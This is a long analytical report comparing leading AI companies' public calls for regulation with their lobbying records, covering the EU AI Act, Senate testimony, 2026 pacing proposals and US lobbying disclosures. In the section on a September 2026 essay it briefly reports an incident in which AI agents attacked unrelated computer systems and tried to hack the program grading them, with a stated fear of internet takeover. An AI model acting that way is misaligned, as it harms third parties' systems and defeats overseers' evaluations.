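# AI companies on regulation: what they say in public and what their lobbying records show

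## What it means for a company's words and lobbying to differ

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly asked governments to regulate AI. They also lobby, mostly out of public view, by meeting officials, sending position papers and proposing changes to draft laws. Critics say the companies ask for far less regulation in those meetings than they do in public. Part of the evidence is now available in lobbying registers, papers that governments have released, letters on bills, and records of political donations.

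The best-known early case concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. Senator Dick Durbin marvelled that large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them" (Tech Policy Press, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Five weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents that TIME magazine had obtained from the European Commission to show that OpenAI had repeatedly asked EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk" under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which was then in draft. That label would have imposed strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI replied that it had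 commented at the request of policymakers and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

Did OpenAI contradict itself? That is less obvious than it looks, and the answer depends on what exactly one compares.

### Terms

A company's *stated position* is what it or its leaders say publicly about a rule or about regulation in general. Its *lobbying position* is what it asks officials or legislators to do about a specific rule, directly or through others. The *gap* is the difference between the two on the same question in the same period.

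A *binding rule* is a legal duty that an authority or a court can enforce, while a voluntary commitment is a promise that the company can drop. Speeches about "regulation" often fail to distinguish the two. When a senator asked about AI and elections, Altman grouped together policies that companies can adopt voluntarily, "some regulation", and public education, though only the regulation could be binding.

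Under these definitions, a stated position can be as vague as "AI needs rules", while a lobbying position always concerns a particular text. This difference causes much of the trouble later. Comparing a general call for rules with an objection to a specific text is the easiest comparison to make, but also the least informative.

### Where lobbying enters

In the EU, the European Commission (the EU's executive) writes the first proposal. The elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each draft amendments, then negotiate a common text that both must adopt. A company can lobby the Commission before any proposal exists, members of parliamentary committees while they draft amendments, and national governments for their votes in the Council. In its September 2022 white paper, OpenAI commented on both a Council draft written by France and a draft from two Parliament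 committees. Parliament approved its version in June 2023, before the final round of negotiation. Lobbying continues after adoption, because officials still have to write guidance on how to comply and lawmakers can amend the law again.

In a US state, a legislator introduces a bill, and committees hold hearings, take letters and testimony, and amend it. The full chamber votes, the other chamber goes through the same steps (only Nebraska has a single chamber), and the governor signs or vetoes the bill. Companies write to the committees, testify, bargain with the bill's author over wording, and may ask the governor for a veto.

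Under both systems, the text of a bill keeps changing, so "the company opposed the bill" means little without a date. A company may oppose the April version and accept the August one.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A company's public statements and its lobbying count as differing only if they address the same question, and OpenAI's did so only in part. In the Senate, Altman asked for licences for the most powerful systems. In Brussels, the dispute was over whether general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, should count as high-risk by default. A person could consistently support the licences and oppose the default. Altman had also criticised the AI Act in public. In May 2023, according to Perrigo, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, a warning he later took back.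 On the AI Act, then, OpenAI's public words and its lobbying were closer together than the Senate testimony alone suggests.

The same error can take subtler forms. In his talk *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel, policy director of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, complains that AI companies discuss massive risks on podcasts but discuss tax credits for training data-centre ventilation engineers in Washington. This is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but asking for a tax credit does not contradict a warning about catastrophe. If a company never raises catastrophic risk with officials, it has no known lobbying position on it. That absence is worth recording, but it is different from a hostile position.

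Both positions also have to come from the same period. OpenAI sent its white paper eight months before the Senate hearing and released ChatGPT in between. More recently, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Anyone who compares those statements with lobbying from the spring of 2026 is measuring a change over time rather than a gap. Similarly, what a company said in September 2026 cannot close a gap from 2025.

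It also matters who is speaking. In July 2026 about a thousand workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). The letter did not commit their employers to a position, so it would be a mistake to treat lobbying that conflicts with it as a company contradicting itself. The definition above does count a chief executive's statements about policy as the company's own. How far to count private donations by executives, or the acts of investors and trade associations, is a matter of judgement, which the later sections call *attribution*.

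### Four things that people call hypocrisy

The plainest kind of difference is a direct contradiction. For example, a company might tell the press that it backs mandatory outside audits, and in the same month ask a committee to delete a bill's audit clause. The two positions conflict whatever the company's motives are. Such cases are hard to establish because someone needs written records of both the public statement and the lobbying request.

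Far more often, a company supports rules in general but opposes each draft. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now accused OpenAI of this, telling Perrigo that it asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, then said no as soon as anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. A single objection proves little, because drafts can be bad. But after enough objections, the general support becomes meaningless, especially if the company never names a draft it could accept. A Commission source said of OpenAI's first meeting in Brussels, in June 2022, that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI sent suggested wording three months later, so its record on this point improved, whatever the merits of the wording.

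A company can also support regulation in public and leave the opposition to its trade association. In the late 2000s, according to *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023), the oil companies Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips backed a US cap-and-trade law, which would have limited emissions and let firms trade permits to emit. They stayed in the American Petroleum Institute while it worked behind the scenes against the same law. A researcher who read only the companies' own statements would have found no gap between their words and their lobbying. Companies can leave an association over such a disagreement, as the electricity companies Exelon and PG&E did when they quit the US Chamber of Commerce in protest at its opposition to regulating greenhouse gases. But staying is weaker evidence of a company's position than its own letter, because an association acts on many subjects and any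 one member may have lost the argument inside it.

Changing one's mind, the last item on the list, is not a gap between what a company tells the public and what it tells officials. In May 2025, two years after proposing licences, Altman returned to the Senate and stressed that ill-considered regulation must not leave American AI "slowed down", Fortune (2025) reported. He made both statements in public, to senators, and they are not strictly opposites, although the emphasis had plainly changed. It is fair to ask why it changed, and whether a company whose views shift this much is a reliable guide to policy.

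### Three explanations

Suppose that a company does praise regulation in general and fight it in particular. Vormedal and Meckling offer a vocabulary for asking why. A firm's *interest* is mostly profit. Its *preference* is how it ranks the possible policies by how well they serve that interest, and its *position* is what it says in a given political setting. A position is sincere if it expresses the policy that the firm likes best. It is strategic if the firm voices support for something it likes less because its favourite cannot win. From this they derive four cases:

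| | Politics runs against reform | Politics runs towards reform |
|---|---|---|
| Firm would lose from reform | It opposes | It gives strategic support |
| Firm would gain from reform | It stays out | It gives sincere support |

**The calls are insincere.** On this view, a company asks for regulation because it expects some anyway and hopes for a mild version. The chief executive of Duke Energy, a heavy coal user, once said that a company facing a parade in Washington can "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". If this explanation is right, support should fade once the threat of regulation recedes, differ from one venue to another, and come with conditions that remove most of the cost. Duke and other coal-burning companies backed cap-and-trade only if they received generous free permits, and they fought proposals to auction them. For AI, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper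 on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, predicts that companies will lobby against restraint much as they lobby against regulation now, partly because their leaders stand to gain so much from continued development. Brakel uses the word hypocrisy but adds that companies with shareholders have little choice.

**The company's calls for regulation are sincere, but it objects to particular designs.** If so, it should make the same objection in public and in private, propose replacement wording that still imposes a real duty, and back the bill once legislators fix the fault. IBM's witness at the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery, asked for "precision regulation" at the point where the technology meets society. Opposing broad duties on the models themselves would be consistent with that testimony.

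This explanation is also more credible if parties without the company's commercial stake raise the same objection. In October 2022 the US government warned the EU that risk-management duties on every provider of general-purpose AI would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet, because a supplier may not see how its customers use the system. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reproduces the passage. The warning is some evidence that the objection had substance, but not strong evidence, because the US government had its own reasons to protect American companies. An objection to a rule's design can also be both honest and convenient. Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on firms that put AI to a high-risk use, which would have moved those duties from themselves to their customers.

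**The calls are sincere because the rules would burden rivals more.** Large English textile mills supported the Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labour, after they had begun installing steam-powered machinery. Their smaller, water-powered competitors still depended on children. Exelon, which generated over 90 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants, expected a net gain from cap-and-trade worth 36 percent of its operating income. If a company supports regulation for this reason, its support should be forceful, lasting and consistent across venues. It should favour duties it already meets, and competitors with higher costs should fight the bill.

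Critics often say that AI companies ask for regulation out of self-interest. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits on the same day. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry steers regulation to its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) briefly raised the possibility that the companies simply wanted to block new competitors. This explanation is weaker for rules that apply only above some threshold of size or computing power, because they exempt newcomers and bind the companies asking for them. Such a rule could still favour one large company over another if the first already does what the rule demands.

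Vormedal and Meckling use two tests to tell sincere support from strategic support. They work out what a firm's interest should be from how it makes money, and they check whether its position stays the same in different settings. Neither test gives clear answers, even for oil companies. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, challenged scholars for assuming that firms prefer market-based climate regulation to no change. *A Snowball's Chance in Hell?* replies that the oil majors' support is more likely to reflect real profit prospects than misrepresentation, since a carbon price would let their natural gas take customers from coal. These scholars at least had figures on fuels and emissions. Nobody has an equally good measure of what a licence or an audit would cost an AI company compared with its rivals, so research on AI companies has to rely more on the second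 test, consistency across settings.

The timing of a company's call for regulation is also evidence of its sincerity, though ambiguous. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology executives were calling for regulation in September 2026 while Congress and President Trump showed no hurry to act. A firm that dislikes regulation has little reason to ask for it when none is imminent, which counts somewhat in favour of sincerity. But public opinion is also a form of pressure, and Vormedal and Meckling point out that a firm may propose a policy because it knows the policy cannot pass. A company risks almost nothing by calling for rules until a legislator puts them in a bill, and what it then writes to the committee is much better evidence of what it wants.

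## Public statements: what the companies have asked for since 2023

A public call for regulation is useful evidence only if the company could later act against it, which depends on how specific the call is. A fully specific call names a duty for developers, an enforcer, a penalty for failing to comply and a start date. It also makes clear whether the rule would be national or international, because a company can praise a treaty that no government is negotiating while opposing a state bill that is under consideration.

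Few of the calls for regulation since 2023 pass this test. Anthropic's calls have become more specific over time, while OpenAI asked for more in its first prominent statement than in its latest.

### Licences in 2023

Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 was fairly specific. He asked for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, safety standards that included tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and audits by independent experts. He therefore proposed a duty, an enforcer and a penalty, but he set no date and did not say how powerful a system would have to be before it needed a licence.

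Six days later Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most advanced projects. They also wanted companies to stay free to build anything below a high threshold of capability. According to the news site The Decoder, they warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", and the systems they had in mind were more powerful than any technology that existed then. If the licence was meant to start at the same level, it would have covered nothing that OpenAI sold in 2023. It would then have restricted OpenAI less than the request in the Senate suggested, but it could still have applied to the company later, because OpenAI was trying to build such systems.

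Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, made a similar call nine days after the hearing. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), it proposed a new agency to license highly capable models. Developers would have to notify the government before large training runs, assess the risks and test before release. Microsoft also proposed licences for the data centres that run such models. These would have applied to its own cloud business, but they might also have kept smaller cloud companies out of the market, so the proposal fits more than one of the explanations for why firms ask for rules.

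The other companies did not support licensing. Google told the US Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred existing regulators, advised by the government's standards institute, to a "Department of AI". Amodei testified to the Senate in July in favour of testing and auditing. Elon Musk, who founded xAI that year, had signed an open letter in March asking for a six-month pause in training the strongest systems. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting regulatory capture, although he was posting under his own name and not announcing company policy. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did agree on a list of voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside security testing before release.

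### Competition with China, 2025

By 2025, licences were no longer among the companies' main requests. Altman returned to the Senate that May and warned against slowing American AI down. At the same hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win the race with China. OpenAI and Google had also asked for one federal framework in place of state laws that spring, in a White House consultation on its AI Action Plan.

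Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, according to ABC News. A company proposing a licensing agency in 2025 would have been asking for much stricter oversight than the administration had just rejected. This may explain the companies' silence on licensing, but it also suggests that their earlier support depended on who was in power.

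Anthropic kept asking for a modest binding rule. When senators were considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Amodei objected that ten years was far too long given the pace of the technology and that the ban could leave no regulator with active oversight, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He wanted a national transparency standard instead. He also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies voluntarily, so the duty he proposed would have required little extra of them at first. Its main effect on them would have been to stop them from quietly dropping the practice.

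Anthropic also cited competition with China but made a different request. In a 19,000-word essay from January 2026, which Semafor summarised, Amodei wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies, and he called for controls on chip exports to China and transparency rules at home.

### A specific statement and a vague one, June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each set out their approach to powerful AI, and the two texts show why specificity matters so much.

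Anthropic (2026) published a framework of duties for frontier developers. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), but only if the developer also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). Independent evaluators would have to test these models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The government could block or delay a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added a duty to publish regular risk reports, which went beyond existing law in California and New York. In an essay of the same name, Amodei described political institutions as slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted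 President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

OpenAI wrote that powerful systems "must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control."

Suppose a committee is considering a bill with mandatory testing and a power to block releases, and lobbyists for both companies ask it to remove that power. The request would contradict Anthropic's public statement but not OpenAI's sentence about human control. OpenAI's lobbyists could argue that the company has excellent internal controls, or that the agency is incompetent, without contradicting that sentence. They could also cite it in support of the bill. In the same post, OpenAI opposed concentrating power among a few "companies, governments, or individuals", which its lobbyists could use to argue against a strong regulator.

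A low count of contradictions may mean that a company is consistent, or only that it has never committed itself to anything. Anthropic's precise statements exposed it to the charge of contradicting itself, while OpenAI's vagueness protected it.

A clearly stated duty can still be weak in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a framework from the same month that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so evaluation before release would depend on CAISI having enough staff.

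### The call for a slower pace, September 2026

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a new request, that companies slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. His second was an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

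His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of its competitors. He named no authority or penalty for the other two steps.

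Amodei also explained why he had not asked for this earlier. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The argument is open to doubt, but it is a public reason for changing his mind. Altman gave no equally explicit reason for his shift between 2023 and 2025.

Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the direction, according to VandeHei and Allen. This support did not bind any of the three to Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and they could still oppose almost any bill that followed without contradicting themselves. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", ABC News reported, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him.

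### The White House accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The six were Amodei, Musk, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft was not among the signatories. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduced much of the wording. Each company promised four layers of control:

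1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any faults
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with the problems

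These duties are concrete enough that an outsider could ask whether a company has such a committee, but nobody enforces them. Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. On legislation, the signatories said only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

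The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That comparison is generous, because an auditor whom the company selects, and who assesses whether its controls operate as intended, may see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access. The accord is also Meta's main public commitment of the autumn, since Zuckerberg is not among the reported backers of either of Amodei's essays.

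### The statements of 30 November

By late November the Democrats had won both houses of Congress and were due to take control in January. Stanton noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that Democratic leaders had already joined calls for an AI bill. Federal legislation had become a real possibility, though Trump could still veto it. On 30 November, three of the companies spoke within hours of one another.

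Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered an outline for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way of pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, worked through the rest:

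- Developers would have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, well before any release.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process.
- To pace the frontier, a qualified agency would hold back models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. In September Amodei had also considered a cap on computing power.
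- Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not shield a company from lawsuits.

Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train, which seems right. Three and a half years after Altman's testimony, the head of a rival company returned to something like Altman's proposal, in more detail.

OpenAI's own statement that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, was much thinner. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described the limits as something for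 the labs to agree on. As Parekh observed, Altman and Brockman gave the government no role. They also proposed no waiting period or enforcement. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the memo, called it a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because pausing training costs money, and OpenAI also disclosed that it had voluntarily paused training its most capable models in September.

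Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact under which humans must always control AI. In an interview that week, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that "there is no path forward without regulation". His statement was much less committal than the blueprint Microsoft had published in 2023.

The following comparison shows how specific the main statements are. A dash means that the statement, as published or reported, does not specify the point.

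| Statement | Duty | Enforcer | Penalty | Date | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Licence, safety tests, audits | New US agency | Loss of licence | – | National |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Licences for top models and their data centres | New US agency | No licence | – | Mainly national |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Independent tests, risk reports | US government | Blocked or delayed release | "Near term" | National |
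| Amodei, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators, limits on pace | – | – | At once, for Anthropic's own evaluators | Both |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Four layers of control | – | – | – | US companies, voluntary |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Five principles, including a 60–90 day wait | Agencies or licensed testers | Blocked release or training run | – | National, with states and other countries free to adopt it |
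| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Proof of safeguards at each threshold | – | – | – | Shared among labs |
| Hassabis, November 2026 | Human control of AI | – | – | – | International |

The date column has the fewest entries, which is partly to be expected because legislators decide when a law takes effect. But a company that supports a duty without saying when it should start can later ask for a delay of several years without contradicting itself. The calls for international action are the hardest to test, because there is no text yet for companies to lobby on.

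### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, had objected to Anthropic's proposals before the November essay. In October, a confidential bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Those figures match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, so the draft seems more to add detail to the June framework than to retreat from it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced a post in which Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that with a threshold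 of 10²⁵ operations it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

On 30 November he made the economic argument explicit. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a big lab with a single family of models can absorb but a business that builds many small custom models cannot.

Anthropic can make either of two replies, but it could hardly use both to defend the same rule. The first is that the June framework would exempt startups with modest revenue and research spending, however large their models. Sacks is right that a fixed computing threshold catches more firms each year as computing gets cheaper, but the financial condition would still protect most of them if the bill keeps it. The second reply, which VandeHei and Allen attribute to AI safety advocates, is that small models are dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download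 and strip of safeguards. Anyone who argues this accepts that small developers would bear costs and thinks those costs are justified.

Some people who want regulation share part of Sacks's suspicion. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to reject rules but did not want to leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had written in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is roughly what a critic would expect the leading company to want. But Anthropic has also taken some delays alone. VandeHei and Allen report that it pushed back its release schedule and postponed the first stage of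 training its next model by six weeks, though no rule required its competitors to wait.

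## US federal lobbying reports: spending and subjects, but not sides

The large AI companies file public reports on their US federal lobbying four times a year. These reports give a usable account of how much each company spent and a rough idea of the subjects it lobbied on, but they almost never show what the company wanted.

### Who has to report, and what

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 sets two conditions for counting someone as a lobbyist. The person must make more than one lobbying contact for a client, which means a meeting or call with, or a message to, a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive branch official. Lobbying, including the research and preparation behind those contacts, must also take up at least 20 percent of the person's work for that client over three months. A company that employs a lobbyist must register if it expects to spend more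 than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter.

Congress amended the Act in 2007 to require fuller and more frequent reports. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate collect them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* explains. A quarterly report contains the filer's total spending, codes for the general issue areas, a description of the specific issues, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names. The Act requires bill numbers only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives filers a good deal of freedom over whether to list them.

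The federal lobbying form doesn't ask filers to report whether they supported or opposed a bill. It also has no place for meeting dates or the names of the officials, though EU records give some of these details. Filers can state their position voluntarily. In Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, an organisation wrote that it had "lobbied in support of" legislation to rein in big technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same, but the law does not require it.

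### Anthropic's report for early 2026, line by line

Lines 1 to 11 of Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March give the filer and the period. The report lists Anthropic as both registrant and client, so this is the company's own report, not one by a firm it hired.

Anthropic (2026) reported $1,560,000 in lobbying expenses on line 13. This is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and covers all the lobbying in the report. On line 14, Anthropic chose Method A, which uses the LDA's own definition of lobbying. The other two methods use definitions from tax law, which can include more, such as state lobbying. Two companies' totals are therefore strictly comparable only if both use the same method.

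Line 15 gives the issue area, and lines 15 to 19 repeat for each area. Anthropic chose three: the computer industry, science and technology, and defence. Line 16 lists the specific issues. The first two areas have the same 16 entries, and the defence area repeats 11 of them. Only three entries include a bill number. One of these is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Anthropic connects with export controls and with distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Some of the other entries are very broad. The entry closest to the subject of binding rules reads "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could describe lobbying either for or against mandatory testing.

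Line 17 names the House, the Senate and the White House Office. Line 18 lists the same seven lobbyists for each of the three issue areas, so readers cannot tell who discussed which bill with whom. A column for former government posts is filled in for the three lobbyists who were new that quarter, and includes a White House liaison to the Senate and a congressman's deputy chief of staff who had left that job in January. The column is blank for the other four. Filers disclose such posts when they first list a lobbyist and can leave the column blank afterwards, so a blank does not mean that a lobbyist never worked in government. Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, describes one of the four as an 11-year chief of staff to a Republican congresswoman. The remaining lines, on foreign interests and lobbyists' criminal convictions, are blank.

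Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter is more detailed, covering seven issue areas and 12 numbered bills, and adds the Commerce and Treasury departments to the bodies contacted. It still does not indicate whether Anthropic supported or opposed any of the bills.

Because the reports omit which side a company took, the entry on export controls could cover opposite requests. It could refer to lobbying for stricter rules, since Amodei had publicly asked for controls on chip exports to China. It could also refer to lobbying for looser ones, since the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself in June 2026. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company's models went offline and that it rushed to negotiate. Anthropic may well have spent that quarter asking for tight controls on other companies' chips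 and looser ones on its own models.

OpenAI discloses much less. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 names four lobbyists and no bill. The most detail it gives on subjects is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright", with privacy replacing copyright in one of the three issue areas. Lobbying that OpenAI paid for has been easier to trace when an outside firm reported it. The records that ProPublica compiled for one such engagement include a 2024 bill by Representative Ted Lieu. Anthropic's own reports list many bills and OpenAI's list none mainly because the two companies fill in the form differently.

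### What the companies spent

The table gives each company's own reported spending in millions of dollars. Alphabet's figures come from the reports of Google, its main subsidiary. A dash means the analyses named below give no separate figure for that company and quarter.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Microsoft | Alphabet (Google) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.94 | – | about 2.9 | 8.0 |
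| Q2 2025 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.62 | – | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 1.3 | about 2.4 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.20 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 2.69 | 3.57 | 5.99 |
| Q3 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | 5.9 |

Most of these numbers come from Axios' quarterly summaries of the filings. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) covers the first half of 2025. It also mentions a separate report of $150,000 by OpenAI's nonprofit arm, which the table leaves out. Nvidia then tripled its spending in a single quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia cut their spending slightly at the end of the year, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic outspends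 OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported record spending by OpenAI and Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Both companies broke those records in the second quarter.

The remaining figures come from several sources, and some are calculated from other numbers. Nvidia's figure for early 2026 is from Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gave Microsoft's second-quarter spending and its percentage rise, which imply about $2.4 million for the previous quarter. Google's figure for early 2025 is Alphabet's annual total of $13.1 million minus its spending in the rest of the year. The annual total is a Bloomberg number repeated in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Subtracting Microsoft's known quarters from its annual total leaves about $5 million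 for the two missing quarters combined. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported Meta's spending for the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their lobbying quickly. Four years ago neither they nor Nvidia had a federal lobbyist, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, the six companies in the table were paying for 324 lobbyists, 111 of them working for Alphabet. Another 31 belonged to outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, so their names don't reliably show which company's position they were arguing.

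### Counting the same money twice

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported a much larger figure. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

Those percentages do not match the companies' own reports. If $7.5 million is 23 percent above the second quarter, POGO must have counted about $6.1 million for that quarter, but the three companies reported $1.97 million, $1.2 million and $1.25 million, or $4.42 million in all. A summer spike cannot explain this $1.7 million difference, because it already appears in the spring figures. The difference is smaller for the third quarter of 2025, when POGO's percentage implies about $4.7 million and the companies reported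 $3.8 million.

The most likely explanation is that POGO added the income of outside lobbying firms to the companies' own totals. A registered company must include what it pays such firms in its own reported expenses, according to Akin Gump's *New Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009). The firm then reports the same money as income in a separate filing. For example, Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* lists a total of $240,000 in income from Anthropic across four filings by the firm Aquia Group, which should already be included in Anthropic's totals. Searching the register for Anthropic as a client returns both sets of reports, so it is easy to add them together by mistake.

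Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) seems to contain the same error. It put Anthropic's spending at $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the last two quarters of 2025, but the company's own reports gave about $1 million and $0.84 million. It also counted $210,000 for 2023. Anthropic's first report of its own covers early 2024, as LegiList shows, so the 2023 figure can only come from outside firms' reports.

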